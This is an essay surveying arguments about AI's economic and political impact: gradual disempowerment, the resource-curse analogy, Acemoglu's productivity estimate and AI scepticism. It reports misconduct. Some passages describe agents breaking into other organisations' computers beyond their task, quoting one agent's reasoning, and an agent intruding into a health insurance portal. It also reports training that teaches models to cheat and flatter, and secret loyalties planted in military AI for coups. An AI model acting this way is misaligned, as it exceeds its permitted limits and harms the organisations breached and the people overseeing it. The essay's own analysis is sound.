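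Replacing people's labour could harm them by cutting their wages and, with them, their spending. In the US, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Farmers, shippers and cafés supply coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they work. If their income dries up, producers will sell to whoever has money instead. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and food becomes unaffordable even though the economy is booming.

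The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such an ideology going without followers. They could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the ones people can't resist faster than people learn to be wary of them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing but who have little influence over the states they live in.

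A government funded by taxes on AI companies gains little from a healthy and educated population. An automated army would obey orders to fire on the public, which soldiers drawn from that public may refuse to do, and automated surveillance could let the government stop a protest before it started. Courts and ministries could come to rely on laws so complex that citizens need AI to understand them.

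Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution's influence over another can spread damage as easily as correct it. People usually expect correction, as when a government regulates a market. But suppose that a company replaces its staff with AI and grows rich. It spends some of the money lobbying against a tax on automation and persuading the public that the tax would make goods more expensive. The tax fails, so other companies replace their staff faster. Fewer people then pay income tax, which leaves the government more dependent on the companies it was supposed to regulate. The tobacco industry influenced both policy and culture in this way for decades, even though it still needed workers and customers.

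Kulveit and colleagues doubt that individual restraint would help, because a firm or country that held back would fall behind its rivals. They think the process could end in human extinction, and they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate of the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI is about 50%. They explain why governments would have weaker reasons to look after people, but they don't show that these reasons would become too weak to matter.

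### The comparison with oil states

Countries rich in oil or minerals often have poorer, worse-governed populations than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. A government that gets most of its money from these resources needs little help from its citizens, so it earns little by building schools. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would put every government, and many companies, in the same position.

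Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares in other countries, Drago and Laine would see this as a sign of the curse. They expect it to be worse than the oil version, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces.

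The evidence for a "resource curse" in oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades afterwards, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face, arguing that autocrats who fear a revolt buy off the public with a welfare state.

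Norway did better still, with an oil fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic largely did not.

So a government can live off oil and still treat its people well, if they have some other power over it. This is good news for established democracies and weakens the claim that AI revenue alone would be enough to ruin their citizens. But AI may also take away that other power. Oil money never gave a ruler soldiers who couldn't mutiny, whereas Drago and Laine expect drones and AI surveillance to make revolt hopeless. If they are right, an autocrat with AI would have less to fear than the Sultan of Oman did, though we can't test this by looking at existing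 oil states.

Another difference is that oil states sell to foreigners who earn wages, while a fully automated world economy would have no such customers. Drago and Laine answer that governments, AI companies and owners of land and energy could trade among themselves and spend the proceeds on their own projects, such as colonising Mars. The wage models allow this, because one rich owner's spending on rockets can create as much demand as a million people's spending on coffee.

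### Seizing power without accomplices

Power could also shift much more quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a country. People who tried this in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse, desert or warn the press. AI that does their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

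They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and troops with AI systems that obey only him. An employee of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, so that the weapons it controls turn against the army on a given day. The company's leaders could keep its best model to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into military networks and design weapons. A lead of several months might be enough if AI were improving itself as fast as the AI Futures Project expects.

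Coups in long-established democracies have been rare, but this is weak evidence here because all of those attempts depended on human accomplices. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful systems. But an AI trained to refuse has to judge whether its commander's orders are legitimate, so it is no longer simply obedient, and people who fear loss of control have reason to be nervous.

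### What could keep people's leverage

One objection is that people will always want other people to do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society may reserve for humans even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing. A government could also slow automation throughout the economy. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost all of the output it could have had.

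Restrepo agrees that people may continue to do hospitality, live performance and much other work. As Fortune (2026) summarises his point, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. But he doubts that a human touch will always command a high price. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. Drago and Laine add that demand for human workers is no use without money to pay them, since parents may want human teachers but someone has to fund the school.

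Workers could lose their leverage even if they keep their jobs. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, whereas in his AI economy "we would not be missed". A strike by waiters and musicians would inconvenience people, but it couldn't force a government to do anything. This is the best reply to the objection that people will still have jobs, because it accepts that they will and still explains how they could lose power.

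Spreading ownership is a more promising answer. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on AI, expects the rich to profit by replacing workers with AI while most people lose out. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him blaming capitalism for this rather than the technology. If he is right about the cause, different rules about who owns AI would change the result.

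Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show that ownership is far from widespread today. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Under full automation, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, so taxing wages would raise almost nothing. They favour giving everyone a stake in that capital, or taxing it to pay everyone a basic income.

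These policies would solve the income problem if governments adopted and kept them. Many countries would find that hard, because the AI their economies depended on would belong to foreigners. Growiec and colleagues note that the people of such a country would lose gains that went abroad just as they would lose gains kept by an AI that nobody controlled. Shares also hold their value only as long as laws protect them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of one of Drago and Laine's essays, stresses that the main worry is the position of humanity as a whole, including its ability to change society at all, rather than inequality between people. A population could live comfortably on dividends and still lack that ability.

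Voters could insist on redistribution while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it for their income, so it would gain leverage over them as they lost leverage over it. But dependence on the state doesn't always make people powerless. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and receive large sums from the government, yet politicians are afraid to anger them. Their votes count because elections are fair, but no country has tested whether elections would stay fair if almost everyone were in the same position as pensioners.

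The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this argument leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In their scenario society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas he thinks people facing such a loss would probably organise, resist and fight over it. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major upheaval, possibly before the technology does.

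This is a fair criticism of the idea that the slide would be smooth. Early opposition could succeed where later opposition would fail, because people have the most leverage while companies and armies still need them. But the early stages might be pleasant, with rising output and cheap services, and give people little reason to fight. Kulveit and colleagues propose countermeasures, such as compulsory human oversight of important decisions and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička's point makes ruin less likely than they suggest, though a conflict over who controls AI could end with a small group in charge.

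### Why the argument needs AI to matter economically

This harm occurs only if AI can replace people. If Acemoglu is right that firms will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks, companies would still need staff, governments would still depend on taxes on wages, and a general strike would still bring a country to a halt. Similarly, in a model by Growiec and colleagues, workers keep a substantial share of income however good AI becomes, as long as it remains a tool that people have to operate.

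Evidence of a small economic effect therefore answers this argument much better than it answers Christiano's case for loss of control. Anyone who believes that AI will barely change the economy can't consistently believe that it will make most workers dispensable, though they can believe that it will hurt particular groups, such as cashiers who lose their jobs to self-checkout kiosks. But Acemoglu's estimate covers only about ten years, so it can't rule out the argument for later decades.

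A coup would need the least economic change of any route to ruin described here. Soldiers and senior officials are a small part of the workforce, and AI could replace them before it had much effect on wages elsewhere. But AI good enough to do their jobs could probably also do much civilian work, such as running an insurance office.

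## The case that AI's economic effect will be small

AI can make most workers dispensable only if it can do most of their work profitably. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates, using a calculation short enough to do by hand, that firms will automate about 5% of tasks within ten years. Economists who expect much larger gains have put their own numbers into the same formula, so readers can easily see where they disagree with Acemoglu.

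### Four numbers multiplied together

The formula rests on *Hulten's theorem*, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. According to the theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by that activity's share of GDP times the fraction by which its cost falls. Suppose deliveries make up 10% of a bakery's costs and become 20% cheaper. The bakery can now supply the same bread for 2% less. Rearranging its work, for instance by delivering twice a day, adds almost nothing when the saving is small, because the bakery had already found roughly the best arrangement at the old prices.

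Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks such as drafting letters or checking invoices. He needs the affected tasks' share of GDP and the average saving on them, and he works out each from two numbers:

> TFP gain = (*E* × *F*) × (*S* × *L*)

*E* is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could take over or speed up, and *F* is the fraction of those tasks that firms will find profitable to automate within ten years. *S* is the average saving in labour cost, and *L* is labour's share of the total cost of these tasks.

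The MIT Stone Center, Acemoglu's own research centre, lists his values as 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%. Multiplying the first two gives 4.6% of tasks, which he rounds to "about 5%". Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of those tasks, so a 27% saving on labour cuts their total cost by 14.4%. Multiplying 14.4% by 4.6% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

The 20% is an estimate of how much work the language models of 2023 could affect. The 23% comes from a computer vision study of how often firms would save money by automating work that people do by eye. The 27% is an average from experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers with an AI tool. These tasks are fairly easy and have a clear measure of success. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that they don't represent the economy, and that AI is not yet great at hard tasks. When he allows for smaller savings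 on hard tasks, his estimate falls to the 0.55% he usually quotes.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to buy more equipment and buildings. In a standard growth model, the eventual rise in GDP is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income in the whole economy. With a labour share of 0.6, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by 1.1%. Acemoglu's upper figure of about 1.5% assumes that AI sets off a bigger investment boom.

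### The same formula with larger numbers

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, interpreted the evidence differently and estimated a gain ten times as large as Acemoglu's 0.66%. The last column below shows what his estimate would be if he replaced only one of his inputs with theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
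| Fraction of it that firms automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

Exposure explains more of the gap between the two estimates than any other input. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 20% and changed nothing else, their estimate would fall from 6.8% to 2.3%. Exposure is also hard to measure, because researchers have to decide whether to count only the tasks AI can do alone or also those it can help with. The fraction of exposed tasks that firms automate explains the next largest part of the gap, and the two papers use nearly the same figure for labour's share.

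Acemoglu's result is at the low end of the published estimates. AlbaniaTech's *What AI means for growth and jobs*, an article by Aghion, Bunel and a co-author, reports that the formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, depending on which studies supply the inputs. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* adds a model of how industries buy from one another and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which forecasts for output per worker range from Acemoglu's 0.12 points a year to 3.5. Most of these studies use similar methods and draw on the same limited evidence about what AI does in real workplaces, so his forecast could still be right despite being the lowest.

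Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate that doesn't depend on tasks, by assuming that AI would raise productivity as earlier technological revolutions did. This gave 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The method avoids guessing at four inputs, but it assumes that AI is comparable to those revolutions, which is much of what Acemoglu disputes.

The Anthropic scenarios provide a newer set of inputs. In the "extreme" case, AI performs almost half of today's mental work by 2030. Half of all tasks are exposed to AI, firms use it for 60% of the work in those tasks, and each use more than doubles productivity, so TFP rises by 13.4% in six years. In the "modest" case, the inputs are close to Acemoglu's and TFP rises by 0.7%, though in six years instead of ten. The same arithmetic can therefore describe an economy barely affected by AI or one in upheaval, depending on the inputs.

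### What Acemoglu conceded in 2026

Acemoglu repeated his forecast in July 2026, in an essay for the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*, a magazine published by Microsoft's AI division. The essay drew wide attention in October, when Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, shared it on X, according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*. That was surprising because, according to Inc. Russia, he had predicted in May that AI would reach human level in most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

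The essay keeps both the 5% and 1.5% figures, but Business Today quotes Acemoglu calling the estimate "no more than a guesstimate". He also concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He still thinks the forecast is broadly holding, because few applications are both easy for firms to adopt and able to change how they produce things.

He still assumes that firms will automate only a quarter of the exposed work. The original paper took that figure from the study of computer vision, but the essay bases it on how slowly electricity and computers spread. He writes that power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, yet only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He thinks AI could take even longer, since companies have to divide tasks between people and models, retrain staff and work out what to expect from the technology.

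Acemoglu's favourite example is dictation software, which he has used since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, says that Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but that corporate takeovers, poor marketing decisions and compatibility problems kept most consumers from benefiting for two decades. A later version advertised 99% accuracy, but Acemoglu still has to reread every message because the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence.

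The errors in this example show why a tool that is nearly always right may save little time. The takeovers and compatibility problems are weaker evidence, because they came from one product's bad luck and need not happen to AI. AI can also write much of the software that connects it to a firm's other systems, which a dictation program could not do.

Acemoglu is also doubtful about agents. CuencaHighLife's *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers* quotes him calling the idea that one agent could replace many workers "a losing proposition". An X-ray technician has about 30 tasks, including taking patients' histories and organising archives of images. If an agent did 25 of them well, the hospital would still need a technician for the other five. It might need fewer technicians, though, and the 5% estimate counts tasks rather than whole jobs.

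In the essay, Acemoglu notes that AI has yet to appear in the productivity statistics and that several studies found no clear gain at most firms that use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds only a small effect on national productivity so far. These findings fit Acemoglu's forecast but are a poor test of it, because measured productivity growth often swings by a percentage point from one year to the next. Nobody could detect an annual gain of 0.07% amid such swings, and even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68% would be hard to spot within a few years. Economists who expect a large but delayed effect would also predict little effect so far.

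### What the formula leaves out

The theorem is accurate only for small changes. Suppose half of all work became 99% cheaper. The theorem multiplies the two figures, giving a gain of about 50%. But if people always need the two halves in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes, output could roughly double, limited by the half that is still expensive. If they can switch towards the cheap half easily enough to go on spending half their money on each, output would rise tenfold. The theorem gives the same estimate in both cases because it doesn't account for how easily people can switch.

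The formula also has a maximum output. If AI did every task in the economy and labour cost nothing, Acemoglu's version would return 53.5%, the whole of labour's share. Spread over ten years, that is TFP growth of about 4.4% a year. Even with the extra investment this would encourage, it falls short of the 10–15% annual GDP growth that Amodei forecasts, so the formula rules out such growth whatever the evidence. A theorem about small changes does suit inputs as small as Acemoglu's, but it then only adds up small effects and can't show that the effects will be small.

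The 20% figure is also based on the abilities of old models. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and, most of all, *superforecasters* had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reported that he had also underestimated the pace of progress.

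Updating exposure alone from 20% to 50% would raise Acemoglu's estimate to a still modest TFP gain of 1.7% over a decade. But the inputs are likely to rise together. A model that makes fewer mistakes can do more tasks, is worth using in more of them, and saves more each time because people spend less time checking it. With 50% exposure and Aghion and Bunel's figures for automation and savings, the gain is already above 5%. To defend a small estimate, Acemoglu has to argue that limited adoption will hold the other inputs down however good the models become, so his forecast now depends much more on firms' behaviour than on AI's limits.

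The cost saving shouldn't stay fixed either. A firm that watches prices will replace a worker as soon as a machine becomes slightly cheaper, so it saves almost nothing at first. The large savings come later, as the machine keeps getting cheaper and human labour doesn't. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the original working paper, starts from the four channels through which Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity. His estimate comes from two of them, automation and help with people's remaining tasks. It leaves out further improvement in work that machines already do and the creation of new tasks.

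Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than automation. He told Lichtenberg that podcasts had greatly expanded the demand for news, and that AI would do most for productivity if it let workers offer things they couldn't offer before. He leaves such gains out because he thinks the industry is aiming at something else. In the 2026 essay he describes a tool that would show a teacher which parts of a lesson pupils hadn't understood and suggest how to group them. His research team is building prototypes with a medium-sized language model. He argues that large technology companies have little reason to build such tools because they make money by selling software and advertising, dominate their markets, and dream of a machine that can do everything. He may be right about their motives, but a general-purpose model can help people invent new services even if its makers didn't intend it to.

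The most serious omission from Acemoglu's formula is AI's effect on research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions such as the light bulb from inventions such as the microscope. Productivity grew as people installed light bulbs, and that growth stopped once everyone had them. The microscope helps scientists make discoveries for as long as they use it. The paper calls AI's effect on the innovation process "a crucial open question". Acemoglu's formula treats AI as the first kind of invention. He doesn't deny that it could speed up science, but he considers large economic effects from this unlikely within ten years.

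That was a reasonable position in 2024. Since then, METR has found that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, and AI has produced a great deal of new mathematics. Discoveries still have to become products before they raise GDP, which can easily take ten years for a new drug or alloy. This delay supports Acemoglu's forecast up to its deadline more than it supports any claim that the effect will still be small in the 2040s. Growth models that include automated research can give completely different answers.

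### How a small gain can do harm

In Acemoglu's formula, the amount of work that people lose and the wealth that AI creates depend on different inputs. In a country with 160 million workers, 4.6% of the work amounts to about 7 million full-time jobs. If AI saves 27% of the labour cost of that work, TFP rises by 0.66%. If it saves only 3%, TFP rises by 0.07%, but AI still replaces the same amount of work. Automation that replaces workers but saves little, such as the self-checkout kiosk, is called "so-so automation".

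Companies may automate even when the machine is no better than the worker. If a government taxes wages more heavily than equipment, replacing an employee can lower a firm's tax bill without increasing output. Acemoglu's essay therefore recommends taxing labour and capital at the same rate. Firms may also automate because it is fashionable. In Mint's *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, he writes that many businesses feel pressure to adopt AI before they know what it can do for them. MIT Stone Center's *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (2026) summarises his view that digital technology has increased inequality over the past 40 years and that AI will do the same unless it becomes "pro-worker".

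Some AI products might raise GDP while making people worse off, so a GDP forecast, large or small, is not a reliable guide to whether people will benefit. Acemoglu's 2025 paper illustrates this with an experiment on TikTok and Instagram by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. On average, students wanted about $53 to give up one of the apps for a month while everyone else stayed on it, but would have paid about $19 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. They used the apps mainly because others did, so the apps looked valuable even though the students would have preferred that nobody used them. Acemoglu calculates that if AI created similar products worth 2% of GDP, welfare would fall by about 0.7%. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many AI products will resemble TikTok.

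Acemoglu also worries about AI's effect on knowledge. *Knowledge Collapse*, by joseluischavezcalva, summarises a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. People who work something out for themselves often leave behind information that others can use, such as an answer on a public forum. If AI gives each person a good private answer, fewer people make that effort, and the shared stock of knowledge can shrink even though everyone's decisions improve at first. The paper models this effect but does not measure whether it is happening.

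MIT News quotes Acemoglu describing AI as "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", mainly because it could undermine people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. He is less concerned about superintelligent machines ruling over people. None of these harms requires rapid economic growth, and he thinks they are avoidable. The Living Library's *Harms of AI* reproduces his argument that they come from using AI to empower companies and governments against workers and citizens, and that regulation may have to redirect research because competition may not be enough.

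He would be worried if AI progressed faster than he expects. The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects* quotes him on what would follow if companies did build AGI: "Goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs." Drago and Laine have a similar fear. He regards slow progress as good news because it gives democracies time to regulate the companies.

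### Superintelligence or distorted intelligence

In September 2026 Acemoglu offered his own explanation of why agents had been breaking into other organisations' computers. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) presents it as part of the uproar that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. The Korea Times published the longer version, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026).

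Acemoglu accepts that the models' abilities are real and growing fast, but he blames their faults on the way companies train them. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards high scores on imperfect measures such as user approval, completed tasks and test results, so it learns to cheat, flatter and sound sure of wrong answers. Companies also train one general model for coding, then legal work, then mathematics, adjusting the same network each time. He suspects that each round distorts what the model learned before, though he admits nobody can be sure. He calls the result *distorted intelligence*, a "brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it.

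The Hugging Face incident, he argues, reveals a car with a powerful engine and no working steering or brakes, rather than a supercar that wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the break-in was outside their task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He wants companies to optimise for simpler measures that are harder to game, and to build applications for narrow fields, because a model that only does legal work has less opportunity to cause trouble elsewhere.

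Christiano would agree with much of this diagnosis, because training that rewards cheating is a premise of his own argument. But he and Acemoglu disagree about what such training leads to. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better, and he expects the distortions to make models fragile. So far the fragility has not prevented rapid progress, since Anthropic's test scores have been rising almost twice as fast as before. However, tests of ability are weak evidence of whether a model stays within its instructions, so Acemoglu could be right that models lack reliable restraints and wrong that they are fragile. Capable models without those restraints would be more dangerous than the fragile ones he describes.

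The economist Joshua Gans made a similar objection in October, while answering the daily questions about AI that Acemoglu was posting on X. Gans wrote that these incidents are cases of "super AND distorted intelligence". He compared them with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that ruins everyone in pursuit of paperclips because its makers specified the wrong goal. Safety researchers have worried about this combination for years. Acemoglu's distinction still helps in deciding what to fix, but it can't show that superintelligence isn't a danger.

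Gans objected more strongly to the remedy. He described it as putting walls around the use of AI in advance, as if AI were a laboratory pathogen. If governments had done that from the start, he argued, most current uses wouldn't exist, and experiments would be in the hands of a few. He would rather let people use AI, discover the problems and deal with them afterwards, as societies have learned to do with flawed human beings. (He acknowledged a bias, because such walls would probably have blocked a start-up of his own.)

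Acemoglu wants elected institutions to decide the direction of AI, and he argues that the public should have a democratic say in anything even half as important as AI is supposed to be. Institutions can carry out such a decision by limiting what each AI application may do, but the limits need enforcement. The agents in the Hugging Face case went beyond their limited assignment, so labeling an application "legal work only" achieves little unless something physically prevents the model from doing anything else.

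Gans's approach works well when mistakes are small and found quickly. If an AI teaching assistant explains fractions badly, a teacher can correct the explanation the next day and the company can improve the assistant. His comparison with people is less convincing for powerful agents, because societies can manage dishonest people partly because they catch them and partly because one person can do only limited damage. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's health insurance portal in June, the government didn't hear about it until September.

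## The case that AI is overhyped, and that warnings of ruin are part of the hype

Acemoglu thinks companies are misdirecting a powerful technology, but the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, think its supposed power is mostly a sales pitch. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) calls AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They argue that "AI" is a marketing term, which sellers apply to chatbots, photo-editing tools and programs that help set bail. Lumping these together makes each look cleverer than it is, so an official impressed by a chatbot may trust the bail program too. They would rather people said "automation" and asked what exactly a product automates.

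Their book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their *p(doom)*, the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy, and that talking about them is "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". Meanwhile, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face recognition software matched his driving licence to footage of another man stealing. Three years later they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours because of a similar match, though the car thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

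This case combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: AI can't do what its makers say it can, investors won't recover their money, and talk of catastrophe advertises the product and distracts people from present harms. Marcus is the most prolific defender of the first two, but he accepts only part of the third. He told 아시아경제 in *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"* (2026) that he doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but considers grave harm through bioterrorism, disinformation or military blunders a realistic prospect.

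### Marcus's objections and the mathematics of 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten mathematical problems, using arguments produced by an unreleased model called Astra. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main question in each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade, and reports that Astra used less than $2,000 worth of computing on each. According to Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026), the material was about 250 pages long and included a computer-checkable version of every proof.

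Marcus granted that Astra was amazing. But in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* he accused its admirers of the *fallacy of composition*, in this case assuming that a system great at one kind of mathematics must be great at everything. He also gave a reason to expect the skill not to spread to areas such as military strategy, where nobody can check answers the way a program checks a proof. Because proofs can be checked this way, developers can generate endless practice problems and reward a model only for correct answers.

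Marcus's frequent co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, asked how many problems Astra had tried. Ten successes in ten attempts would mean something very different from ten in 10,000. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus called the announcement "a numerator without a denominator". He added that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had reproduced about half of the results within a day using a model that was already public. Marcus took this to mean that Astra was only a small advance. It also meant that anyone with a subscription already had access to much of the same ability.

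Later results undercut some of the August objections. Davis had written that the ten results were nowhere near the level of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz reports, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain hard computations must take. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is on Hilbert's list.

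Davis had also thought it safe to say that no AI system could *formalise* the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, rewrite it in a language that a computer can check. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of such code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says this is probably more formal code than people have ever written. Translating a human's argument is a different task from producing a new one, but the amount of formal code is no longer an obstacle.

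A program called Lean checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's small core tests every logical step, and that programmers have written this core separately in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the result.

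OpenAI has partly answered the complaint about failures. In October it released hundreds more results. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* counts solutions or progress on 372, a success rate of about 9%. Davis was right to suspect that failures far outnumber successes, though 9% would be an astonishing record for a human mathematician. OpenAI also agreed to publish all its raw data for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, after the experts checking the work asked for it.

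Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided the AI for months. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand. Most of the October results needed much less human help.

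Marcus also compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which amazed people but led to little else. The comparison is imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and has found weaknesses in cryptography. But his point was about fields where a computer can check answers, and those are two of them. The Riemann proof, he notes, relied on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had built over years, and biology and business have no comparable library.

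This is his best surviving objection, and it counts against forecasts of an economic boom more than against fears of catastrophe. Much of the work in the economy is hard to grade. But breaking into a computer is easy to grade, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and much of AI research also has measurable results.

The proofs also haven't solved the problem of reliability. When a program rejects every faulty argument, a model can be wrong a thousand times and still produce a correct theorem. A lawyer or a nurse who consults a model has no program to catch its errors. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But the rate for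 Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% in the firm's October tests, so frequent guessing is not inevitable in language models.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that general intelligence means robust competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on individual tasks can't establish. By that definition, proving even a famous theorem wouldn't show that AGI has arrived. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people understanding, and that this one doesn't. This is a serious objection to the result's value to mathematics, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the machine did.

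Bender and Hanna's description of language models has held up less well than Marcus's. They call the models "text synthesis machines" that produce plausible-sounding output, and "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper Bender co-wrote, which likens them to parrots stringing words together by probability. Aaronson mocked the phrase in a blog post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), then had to explain to indignant readers that he was joking. But the proof checker Lean rejects arguments that merely sound plausible, so if a model's proof passes, the model has produced more than Bender and Hanna describe. Progress in mathematics still doesn't address what happened to Robert Williams, because the Detroit police relied on a different kind of software, facial recognition, and an officer can still fail to compare a photograph with the man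 in front of him.

### How disappointment with AI could damage the economy

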